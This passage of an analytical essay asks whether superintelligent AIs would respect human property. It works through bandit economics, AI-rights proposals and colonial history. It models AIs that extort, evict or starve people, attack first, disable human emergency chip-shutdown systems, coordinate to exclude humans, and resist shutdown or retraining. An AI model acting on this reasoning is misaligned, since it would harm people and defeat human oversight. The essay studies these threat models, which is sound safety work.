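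Barnett allowed that extortion could happen but thought it wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because the economy as a whole creates value. He suggested that people could still have a comfortable retirement, but admitted that he hadn't fully defended this. His reply is weak because a larger total doesn't limit how much an agent can extort. Suppose people would have 100 units on their own, and people and AIs together produce 1,000. An agent strong enough to extort 900 may well be able to extort 950, which would leave people with 50. Even if the retirees ended up with more than 100, they would be paying the agent that threatened them for protection, and no court would protect what they had left.

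Barnett and Byrnes disagree about why people obey the law. Barnett thinks people learn to obey because antisocial strategies usually fail. When one does work, it spreads until institutions adapt, as with students who use ChatGPT to cheat. He expects rational AIs in similar circumstances to learn similar habits. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has an innate wish to do what the people they respect would approve of. Most people never seriously consider theft, so they never find out whether it would benefit them. He estimates that roughly 99% of people care about the prevailing norms for their own sake and will punish the other 1% even when doing so harms their own interests. If people followed norms only out of self-interest, someone would have to watch the police and the judges too.

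If Byrnes is right, peaceful human societies are poor evidence that agents with different goals will obey the law, because their members share the important goal of winning one another's approval. But he supports this mainly with introspection and two sociopaths he has known, and he doesn't say where the 99% figure comes from. The students' cheating suggests that the wish for approval is weaker than he thinks when a rule is easy to break unnoticed. If so, people are more like the agents in Barnett's argument, and their good behaviour depends heavily on the chance of being caught.

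## What restrains an agent much stronger than everyone else?

A thief who expects to be caught has a reason to obey the law. A king whose army could defeat every other force in the country doesn't have to fear punishment, so if he lets his subjects keep their property, it must be because he cares about them or gains by it. An AI system that could defeat everyone else would be in the same position.

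### Bandits who settle down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explains how a ruler much stronger than his subjects could gain by taking less from them than he could. Roving bandits rob a place and move on. Where they compete, people have little reason to produce anything, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit takes over a territory, keeps other thieves out and steals through taxes. He wants next year's harvest to be large because he will get part of it. Olson calls his stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest, and argues that it can leave both him and his subjects better off than under roving banditry.

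Suppose farmers would grow 100 coins' worth of grain a year if nobody took any, and less the more they expect to lose. If the ruler takes a share *t*, they grow 100 × (1 − *t*) coins' worth, and he collects *t* × 100 × (1 − *t*).

| Share taken | Output | Ruler collects | Farmers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

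The ruler does best by taking half, which brings him 25 coins a year. A raider who arrives unexpectedly, when the farmers have grown a full harvest, can seize 100 coins, but then nobody plants again. With a discount factor of δ, settling is worth 25/(1 − δ), which is more than 100 if δ is above 0.75. Patience favours restraint here because the ruler's future income comes from the people he might rob, whereas in the contest over the field it came from getting rid of them.

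If ten bandits taxed the same farmers without coordinating, each would ignore the damage it did to the other nine. Each would take about 9% of the harvest, for a total of 91%. Output would fall to 9 coins, and the bandits would share about 8 of them, a third of what one ruler could collect.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, add that the ruler's stake gives him a reason to pay for public goods. Suppose a canal would raise output by a fifth at any tax rate. Output would rise from 50 to 60 coins a year and the ruler's income from 25 to 30, so he would pay up to 5 coins a year for a canal worth 10 to the country.

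McGuire and Olson also prove that a majority that earns income in the market takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would, and that a majority with a large enough share of the income takes nothing. In the farming example, a group that earned 40% of all income and set the tax for its own benefit would choose about 17%. A group that earned half or more would choose zero, because it would lose more from the fall in its own output than it gained in tax. A powerful agent can therefore have reason to leave others alone if it earns enough of its income under the same rules as they do.

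According to Olson, a ruler who expects to be in power only briefly gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during his rule. If he expects to fall within five years, he would rather seize a mill worth 100 coins than tax it at 10 coins a year, which would bring him at most 50. Records of how long autocrats stayed in power are at least consistent with this.

Olson's ruler wants as much revenue as he can get. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that real rulers do, citing Stalin and Mao. Both held power for decades, so they had time to benefit from their subjects' prosperity. But a ruler who wants to remake society, or to have everyone fear him, may accept less revenue in exchange. An encompassing interest restrains a ruler only to the extent that his goals depend on what his subjects produce.

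Even a large stake in the economy may not be enough to restrain a powerful agent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on the Inquisition in Portugal, which took all the assets of the merchants it convicted and used this wealth to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. Emmer says the church controlled about a third of economic activity in Portugal, so it had a lot to lose from the decline in trade. But the Inquisition acted largely on its own within the church, and it had a religious purpose as well as a financial one.

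### A ruler who can replace his subjects

Suppose the ruler could evict the farmers and work the land with machines that make 80 coins a year. Eviction would be worth 80/(1 − δ) to him, and taxing the farmers would be worth 25/(1 − δ), so he would evict them at any discount factor. He would do this even though the farmers would grow 100 coins' worth a year if nobody taxed them. Because he cares only about the output he receives, he gains from eviction as long as the machines make more than 25 coins a year.

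Patience makes eviction more likely if the machines take time to build. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ruler would go without any income for up to 11 years to get 80 coins a year afterwards, but with a discount factor of 0.5, he would wait only one year.

The farmers could try to offer the ruler more than the machines would bring him. If they promised him a fixed 85 coins a year, they would keep everything they grew beyond that, so they would grow the full 100 and have 15 left. This would be better for everyone than eviction if the farmers could live on 15 coins. If they needed 20, no payment would satisfy both sides. And if the ruler accepted 85 coins this year, nobody could stop him from demanding 90 the next.

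### A superintelligence that wants zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses Olson's argument and similar ones to challenge the view that an extremely capable AI with the wrong goals would destroy humanity. In his model, people own the zinc that an AI needs to make paperclips, and the AI gives no weight to human welfare. He then makes the people's position worse step by step.

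At first, people can still punish the AI. Suppose it gains 6 units by buying the zinc and 10 by stealing it, but loses 5 if people punish it for the theft. People lose 8 units if the theft goes unpunished. If they would lose only 5 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 12, they won't do it, and the AI steals the zinc. People may also let petty thefts go because punishing them isn't worthwhile.

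Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it rivals that are just as strong and control territories of their own. If the local AI takes too much, people can move part of their production elsewhere. Suppose it can take 100 units at once and then only 10 a year after people have moved, or it can skim 25 a year and keep them. Skimming is better if

25/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.83. This protects people only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. The AIs must also leave one another's territory alone without agreeing to stop competing for people.

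If people can't leave, Thompson relies on the AI's encompassing interest. The condition is the same as before, except that people who lose everything produce less instead of moving away. He expects a digital agent to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax or a limit on what it takes, so that people would produce more. But Thompson accepts that this AI could also enslave people. It would then give them food, healthcare and education only to the extent that this increased what it could extract from them.

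In the last version, the AI has a single opportunity to take from people, so it has no reason to care what they produce later. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the AI would gain 40 units from this trade after a delay, or 20 units now by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if it values a delayed unit at least half as much as an immediate one. People keep their side of the bargain because the AI could otherwise collect the debt by force.

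This is a clever solution for goods that don't exist yet, but it doesn't protect what people already have, such as a mine or a field. In Thompson's model of this last situation, the AI also has no way to force people to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The ruler with the machines is a counterexample. However patient he is, he evicts farmers who can't punish him or escape, because he can make more from the land without them. In Thompson's models the AI can't evict or replace people, so his conclusion also requires that the AI gain more by keeping them as producers than by using their land, energy and materials itself.

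He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more incentive to find a way to pay. But being desperate to pay doesn't give people anything the AI wants.

Thompson also mentions a restraint that doesn't depend on people being useful. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that an AI that wanted all resources would have to delegate the job of acquiring them to other AIs, and might hold back because it couldn't control those AIs. Thompson instead assumes that his AI is strong enough to control its subordinates.

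### Making trade worth more than war

People may have better options while AIs are still weak enough to lose a war. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, focuses on such AIs. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company will usually want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, and the AI will want to prevent this. Each side can attack the other or ignore it.

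| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack, and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't deter them, because they already expect people to shut them down.

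Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a promise not to shut the AIs down would be enough, since people could still force them to work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 units to prefer obeying to rebelling, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to ignoring them. If people could get 5,000 by attacking AIs that didn't fight back, they could leave the AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500, which would satisfy both conditions. If they could get only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. People could also break the promise later, and the AIs would know this.

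Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small contract, such as one that gives an AI some computing power in return for a vaccine. In their example, each side gains 3 units from a contract that both keep, but only 2 if one side breaks it and pays damages. The two sides can keep making such contracts indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them, each has gained more than the 5,000 units it could get from a surprise attack.

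This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting would generally just mean that more contracts were needed, but that is wrong for most discount factors. If the discount factor from one contract to the next is 0.99, an endless series of contracts is worth only 300 units today, so no number of them would outweigh the 5,000 units gained by attacking. The discount factor would have to be above 0.9994. The numbers are only illustrative, though, and real trade might bring in much more. If it brought each side 600 units a year, it would be worth 6,000 units at a yearly discount factor of 0.9, and both would do better to trade. The model also keeps the gain from attacking fixed, but trade would make both sides richer and so leave an attacker more to seize.

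Even if trade is worth 6,000 units, both sides will attack if each expects the other to. Suppose an AI thinks people will attack with probability *p*. It expects 6,000 × (1 − *p*) from trading and 5,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* from attacking, so it trades only if *p* is below one half. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights could make trade the focal point. They suggest granting these rights early, when people could still profit from exploiting weak AIs, because giving up that profit would show that people meant to keep the peace.

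Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But each of these groups can produce things that the other wants, so the findings are weak evidence of how an agent would treat people whose work it no longer needed.

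### What comparative advantage doesn't guarantee

AIs and people could also trade the resources they already own, but this trade would end once each resource belonged to whoever valued it most. Salib and Goldstein accept that a lasting peace would then require human labour to stay useful to AIs. Like Thompson, they rely on comparative advantage. An agent has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing the task than others would, even if the others are better at it.

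In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice would lose $500 in earnings by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend its computing power on primes.

But Alice would never pay Betty more than $500. If Alice could run a copy of herself for $5 an hour, the copy could do the return for $2.50, so she would pay Betty no more than that. Betty could still have a comparative advantage in tax returns and be better off with $2.50 than with nothing, but she couldn't live on it. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs can copy themselves, so they expect chips or energy to limit AIs more than time does. People could earn high wages if chips stay scarce and human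 labour saves a lot of them, but their wages could fall below the cost of food if running another copy is cheap.

The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that everyone's property is already safe. It shows that Alice gains more by trading with Betty than by ignoring her, but Alice might gain even more by robbing her. Suppose an AI gains 4 coins a day by hiring a farmer, but could make 30 coins a day by covering her farm with solar panels. If it can take the farm for nothing, it will. If a court makes it pay, it may buy the farm, and the farmer can live on the money. Her protection then comes from the court rather than from her comparative advantage, and the court could also protect an owner who produced nothing.

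*AI Rights for Human Safety* acknowledges this danger. People need energy to live, so an AI that was short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let them starve. If it was short of specialised chips instead, it could pay people in energy and use their labour to save chips. Salib and Goldstein think such trade could last however capable the AI became, and that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it would need a reason not to seize existing power stations while it built the reactors. It might also want the land people occupy.

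### When the balance of power shifts

A peace based on trade can break down before the AIs are strong enough to win easily. Suppose trade still brings each side 600 units a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, but people expect the AIs to be able to destroy them without risk in five years. Trading until then is worth only about 2,460 units to people, while a surprise attack now is worth 5,000. Trade would be the better choice for people only if they expected at least 18 years of peace. The AIs can work this out, so they have a reason to attack first.

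Legal rights could speed up the shift in power, because AIs could use their earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because, in their model, AIs without rights would attack anyway. They argue that rights would at worst delay the war, but the delay could give the AIs time to become unbeatable.

To keep AIs from becoming too powerful for the law to restrain, one proposal is that AIs with rights should also have duties. The law could forbid them to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and could require them to report how they use computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose its property or its right to trade. The penalties would have to be large enough to deter an AI that expected to escape the law altogether once it was strong enough.

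The weaker side can also protect itself by making victory less valuable. In another of their examples, people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so it will accept any division that gives it more. A much stronger AI would demand more. If it had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of what it wanted, it could expect about 98% from fighting, and people could keep at most about 2%. But if people could destroy half of what it wanted before they lost, the AI could expect only about 50%, and people might keep up to about half.

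Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since this would probably harm AIs much more than people. The system would deter the AIs from attacking even if human labour were worthless to them, as long as they believed that people would use it. But the AIs would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking.

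## Can a group keep the law among its members and take from outsiders?

People who could neither hurt an AI nor do any work it wanted might still keep their property if AIs couldn't take it without putting their own property at risk. Much of Guive Assadi's case for AI property rights depends on this possibility. He allows that people may end up living off land and shares while AIs do all the work, whereas Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs continuing to want human labour. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, AIs could be like the favoured group in Weingast's model, whose property was safe while the ruler robbed others.

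### Why AIs might protect idle owners

Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take it. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that taking everything would destroy trust in property everywhere. Owners in other states would fear being next. Even people who lost nothing would find less to buy, because insecurity would cut production, as he thinks it did under War Communism.

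Alaska is an easy case for this argument. If all other Americans split the trillion dollars, each would get about $3,000, which is little compared with the risk of losing a house. And since Alaskans are much like other Americans, a rule that exposed them to robbery could also expose people in Oregon.

Assadi treats the security of property as a focal point. It doesn't depend on affection, shared values, the balance of power or even direct trade, so he thinks it could protect people whose labour was worthless. He also argues that property isn't a deep human instinct. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described hunter-gatherer bands that ridiculed, ostracised and occasionally murdered skilled hunters who wouldn't share their meat. If large societies protect property because it helps them coordinate, machines with very different values could have the same reason to protect it. But the bands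 Boehm described were also coordinating, on a rule that took from their most productive members.

An AI that robbed people would also have to consider that it could become obsolete itself. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Assadi why useful AIs would fear sharing the fate of useless people. Like Barnett, Assadi answered that even useful AIs would expect newer ones to overtake them. They would therefore want protection for owners who no longer do useful work, including people.

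Filan pointed out that progress might eventually stop, leaving some AIs that nothing could overtake. The argument for restraint could then fail. If everyone knew that the tenth generation of AIs would be the last, that generation could safely rob the ninth. The ninth, expecting to be robbed whatever it did, would have no reason to spare the eighth, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation until none had a reason to spare people. Assadi answered that fashions and social life would keep changing even if engineering didn't. The AIs best at making one craze among 12-year-olds might be bad at making the next. This may be enough, because restraint can survive as long as no generation can be sure it is the last.

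Some AIs might still be confident they would never become obsolete. Assadi suggested weaker AIs could restrain them by refusing to work or asking for higher wages. Suppose the strongest AIs pay weaker AIs 40 units a year, and could once take 10 units from people. If the theft frightened the weaker AIs into demanding 3% more, the strongest would pay an extra 1.2 units a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those extra payments would have a present value of 12 units, so the strongest AIs would lose 2 units overall.

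Filan replied that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas human conquerors have never been able to fill captured land with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first. He also thought small models might always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would just end up having to build more of them. Both of Assadi's answers are plausible, but neither gives an individual AI a reason to go on strike when others steal from people. It would lose wages, and the strike would fail unless many others joined.

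### Rules that would leave people out

Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another focal point. He considers three alternatives: rights for a single superintelligent AI, rights only for agents far better than people at coordinating, and rights for all AIs but not for people.

If one AI can do everything it needs by itself, no other agent's opinion of it matters, and Assadi agrees that it would have no instrumental reason to leave people anything. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome plausible, though not certain. They add that several AIs might jointly build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid competing. They count any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a billion copies of a model that all work towards the same end would be one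 agent. The number of AIs is therefore a poor guide to how many independent owners there would be.

If several AIs remain, they might coordinate in ways that people can't. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could easily check whether they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted. People couldn't safely join such a deal, because they wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

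Assadi calls an AI of this last kind a treaty bot. He warns that one party might hide a back door in it, and that a less capable party might be unable to inspect it properly. He also doubts that sharing code would help much, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He thinks better reasoning would not remove Fearon's two obstacles to a deal, private information and the commitment problem. He told Filan that two models could be merged by averaging them, but that nobody had much use for this. He saw more value in simulating a possible business partner in a thousand situations to find out whether the partner would commit fraud. He thought people could also be partners in that kind of deal if AIs could simulate them. Filan expected simulating an AI to take far fewer resources than simulating a person.

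AIs could uphold rights for themselves alone without merging or trusting each other perfectly. But Assadi argues that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and that wars are seldom fought to exterminate the other side. He also sees no strong reason why the sides would be AIs and people rather than mixtures of both. He thinks refusing AIs any rights would do the most to divide them from people, because it would give all AIs the same grievance. He notes that the slaves in Rome's Third Servile War crucified captured citizens, and that Haiti's first emperor ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

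Yudkowsky and Soares think the line between members and outsiders would be obvious. Nobody concludes that a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Likewise, an AI could take people's property without other AIs suspecting that it would take theirs. People never respected the dodo's property, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect that of people from other cultures. Two AIs could agree on what each of them owned without agreeing that slow, much less capable creatures owned most of the Earth.

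Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict how the city's humans would take over, but it would be strange to expect the arrangement to last. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that legal ownership won't survive for long without the power to enforce it.

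Mice can't understand a contract, however, or hire a lawyer. Assadi cites Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. If they could, people might hire ants to clean the insides of pipes. People and AIs can already communicate, so Assadi compares their relationship to the one between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't rob him.

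The ice-cream seller shows that a simple business can survive alongside a very complex one, but he doesn't have to rely on Amazon's restraint, because courts and police protect him and are stronger than Amazon. If AIs became stronger than every court, people could infer little about their own safety from his.

Filan pressed the comparison with animals further, pointing out that people kill pigs even though a pig has some sense of not wanting to die. Assadi answered that animals don't respect the rule, and that until recently hardly anyone had thought about setting an example for future machines. AIs, by contrast, Assadi added, would know from the start that other AIs would come after them. Filan noted that even among people who work on the risks of AI, vegetarians are a minority. These people expect something more capable than themselves to arrive, but for most of them that hasn't been reason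 enough to spare pigs. They may doubt that an AI would copy their example, but a powerful AI could have the same doubt about its successors.

### How large must the risk be?

The dispute can be reduced to one inequality. Suppose an agent can gain *g* by taking from outsiders, and that doing so raises by *q* its chance of later losing its own holdings, which are worth *L*. Write *d* for the discount factor between now and that loss. An agent that cares only about its average wealth holds back if

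*g* < *d* × *q* × *L*.

With *g* = 10, *L* = 100 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 90*q*, so *q* must exceed about 11%. The threshold is higher if the loss would come later, as it might for an AI that fears becoming obsolete, and lower if the outsiders own less. In the table, *L* stays at 100 and the discount factor is 0.9 a year.

| Gain from taking | Loss would come after | Restraint pays if *q* is above |
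|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 11% |
| 10 | 10 years | 29% |
| 10 | 22 years | No *q* is high enough |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.1% |
| 1 | 10 years | 2.9% |
| 1 | 22 years | 10% |

An AI that owns nothing has an *L* of zero, so the risk of setting a precedent can't deter it. Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose. He also expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, which would make the gain from taking people's share smaller relative to what each AI might lose. Rapid progress would also help, as long as no single AI got far ahead of the rest, because an AI that expects to be obsolete next year has more to fear from the precedent than one whose position is safe for decades.

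Assadi is right only if *q* stays above the threshold even after people have stopped being useful or dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that *q* would then be close to zero, in which case even a tiny gain would be worth taking.

How much a theft from people would alarm other AIs depends partly on how common such thefts are. Suppose 60% of AIs never steal, 30% would rob only people and 10% would rob anyone. An AI with no record then has a 10% chance of being one that would rob anyone. If the others see it rob people, that chance rises to 10 out of 40, or 25%. Suppose the others seize an AI's holdings with a probability equal to this chance. Robbing people then raises the thief's risk of seizure by 15 percentage points, which is enough to deter it when *g* is 10 and the loss would come next year. But if 80% would rob only people and 10% would rob anyone, the same theft raises the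 chance only from 10% to about 11%. An AI would therefore have little reason to refrain from robbing people unless most other AIs also refrained.

Inspection would weaken the restraint even in the first case. Suppose AIs could catch nine out of ten of the AIs that would rob anyone. An AI that passed inspection would then have a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, or 3.2% if it had also robbed people. That difference of about two points is too small to protect anyone in the example.

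But an AI can't learn by inspecting other AIs how minds that don't exist yet will treat it, and Assadi's argument from obsolescence is about those minds. To avoid the problem he describes, the AIs would also have to control the design of their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that AIs could jointly build a successor is therefore a stronger objection to his argument than their suggestion that AIs could read one another's minds.

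Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing people, even though it would be better off holding back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one robs people is about 63%. Once one has, the others have less reason to hold back, because the precedent exists whatever they do. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. Having more AIs means that more of them could punish a thief, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will set the precedent.

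### Native American land

Settlers in North America built a society with very secure property on land that had belonged to other people. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) explain how the settlers acquired that land by comparing how hard it was to fight and to bargain. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* describes how this theory accounts for the shift from buying land to taking it. Eastern tribes farmed and had clear rights to land that other tribes recognised, so buying was fairly easy. The Plains tribes followed the bison, so their claims were harder to enforce and trade. After the Civil War, a standing army made fighting much easier for the settlers.

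The record roughly fits this. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades and then soared while treaties ceased. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the peaceful period at about 1830. If the turn to violence began in the 1830s, the standing army can't have started it, because Reason traces that army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and The American Conservative traces it to the years after 1865.

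Peaceful purchase wasn't free exchange either. Buyers had paid some $800 million for Indian land by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, but the prices reflected what each side expected to happen if talks failed. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less. The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that the colonists chose the mix of trade and force that got them land most cheaply. Open war was expensive and therefore rare. Settlers did much to weaken the tribes' hold on their land without war, by spreading disease and depleting the game the tribes lived on.

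Rules that the newcomers applied among themselves are central to Kades's account. To avoid fighting over territory, the European powers agreed that whichever of them discovered it had the claim to it against the others, though they often broke this rule when it didn't suit them. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire Indian land. Settlers could no longer bid against one another for it, which kept the price down. Law among the insiders thus made it cheaper to take from outsiders, and an agreement among AIs might similarly make taking from outsiders easier.

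The settlers' own property doesn't seem to have become less secure as a result. The *M'Intosh* ruling went against a few white claimants, whose titles came from private purchases from Indian nations in the 1770s. But the government surveyed the land it acquired, sold it at auction and registered the titles. From 1841 it gave squatters the first right to buy the plots they occupied. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing in 1840, thought that no country had a keener love of property than the United States. Assadi's reasoning implies that the settlers should have worried that their land would be taken next, but the line between them and the tribes was clear enough that few had reason to.

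### The Cherokee case

The Cherokee are a harder test for Assadi, because they had done much of what he wants AIs and people to do. They had signed treaties with the United States, adopted modern farming, and set up a government resembling the American one. When Georgia tried to take over their territory, they went to the Supreme Court, which held in 1832 that the state's laws had no force there. The federal government said it couldn't protect them, and the army marched them to what is now Oklahoma.

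Assadi replies that this was irrational as well as unjust. President Jefferson had earlier tried to persuade the tribes to adopt modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest. Assadi thinks this policy was working. When Andrew Jackson's government broke its word to the Cherokee, other tribes had less reason to negotiate, and the wars that followed were worse. He blames racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out.

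He may be right about the country as a whole, but the settlers in Georgia got the land while other people paid for most of the fighting. Suppose a settler gains 10 coins by taking a field, and this causes a war that costs 100 coins. If a thousand taxpayers split the bill evenly, his share is a tenth of a coin. Jefferson had complained of this in 1792, writing that a few intruders' settlements could cost everyone else a thousand times their value in war taxes. The Independent Institute makes a related point about the later army, which let settlers and railway companies pass on the cost of taking land. An AI could benefit in the same way if it kept everything it took while the damage to trust was spread across all owners.

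Even the policy Assadi prefers would be a grim precedent for people. He described it to Filan as a semi-coerced sale and accepted that it was economically rational but not just. People might survive comfortably under such a deal and still lose nine tenths of their property.

### When did taking spread to insiders?

Assadi points out that most conquerors didn't take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands until 1948, after British rule in India had ended. The Mongols are said to have planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. But like Olson's stationary bandit, these conquerors needed local people to govern or to produce taxes, so their restraint is weak evidence about how a conqueror would treat owners who did nothing for it.

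Assadi considers nineteenth-century Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that clearly benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and they had since lost many technologies. British settlers killed many of them in a series of small clashes and moved most of the survivors to an island, where the majority died. Assadi argues that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no central authority. That is doubtful, since the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson negotiated with many of the survivors in the early 1830s and persuaded them to surrender. Nothing in Assadi's account suggests that the settlers' own titles became less secure afterwards. He finds the case less worrying because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property, though the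 Cherokee case weakens the second reason.

Uganda in 1972 fits his argument better. President Idi Amin gave the country's Asian minority 90 days to leave, and his government handed their shops, farms and factories to soldiers and supporters. The economy shrank in the following years, and soldiers preyed on African Ugandans too. But Amin had taken power in a coup the year before, and his troops had already massacred soldiers from rival ethnic groups. Property would probably have become less secure under him even without the expulsion. The expulsion may have made it less secure still, but one can't tell by how much.

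Seizures of foreign companies are a less violent test. Mexico took over foreign oil companies in 1938 and later compensated them, and Mexican private industry grew for decades afterwards. Chile nationalised its large copper mines in 1971 and at first refused to pay the American companies for the biggest ones. President Salvador Allende's government also took over many Chilean-owned firms and farms. The military government that overthrew him in 1973 returned many of these to private owners. It kept the mines but agreed to compensate the American companies. Chilean owners who stayed out of politics were then fairly secure. Whether a government believed in private ownership at home seems to have mattered more than the precedent of taking from foreigners.

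None of these cases has a proper comparison, so they can't be used to estimate *q*, but they do show that it varies a great deal. Taking seems most likely to spread when the taker's own side has no working rules, as in Amin's Uganda, or when the boundary around the victims can move. Assadi's own example of a moving boundary is Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. The boundary between people and AIs would be hard to move if every owner were plainly one or the other. Firms owned jointly by people and AIs would blur it, which is a good reason for Assadi to want mixed ownership.

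### Many AIs and gradual change

Assadi's argument requires many different AIs that improve gradually, so that they come to depend on human property law before they are strong enough to do without it. The main threat to this assumption is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software so fast that one AI or a small group becomes far more capable than everyone else.

He discusses a model of this by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research, their speed rises with their efficiency, and the first doubling of research takes a year. If *r* is 2, the AIs are then four times as fast. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes about half a year, and ten doublings take less than two years. If *r* is 0.5, the AIs are only 1.4 times as fast after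 the first doubling, so the next one takes about 1.4 years, and ten take about 75. Progress therefore keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and keeps slowing down if it is below.

Estimates of *r* are very noisy. Assadi most trusts the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which is the lowest of the software estimates. Outside software, *r* is usually below 1 where researchers can measure it well, as with soybean yields, but estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that research also had growing supplies of computing power and data. During an explosion, the number of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce all new data themselves, so he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%.

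His reasons support some reduction from 50%, but he doesn't show why the chance should fall by a factor of five to ten. Later developments have also weakened his picture of AIs that can't yet fully replace junior programmers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. That same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

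So far, faster automation hasn't produced an obvious explosion. Epoch AI's index of the most capable models rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, without clearly accelerating. But developers were adding computing power throughout, so the index can't show what would happen if AIs had to improve with a fixed number of chips. The evidence from late 2026 makes Assadi's estimate look too confident, though it doesn't support any particular alternative.

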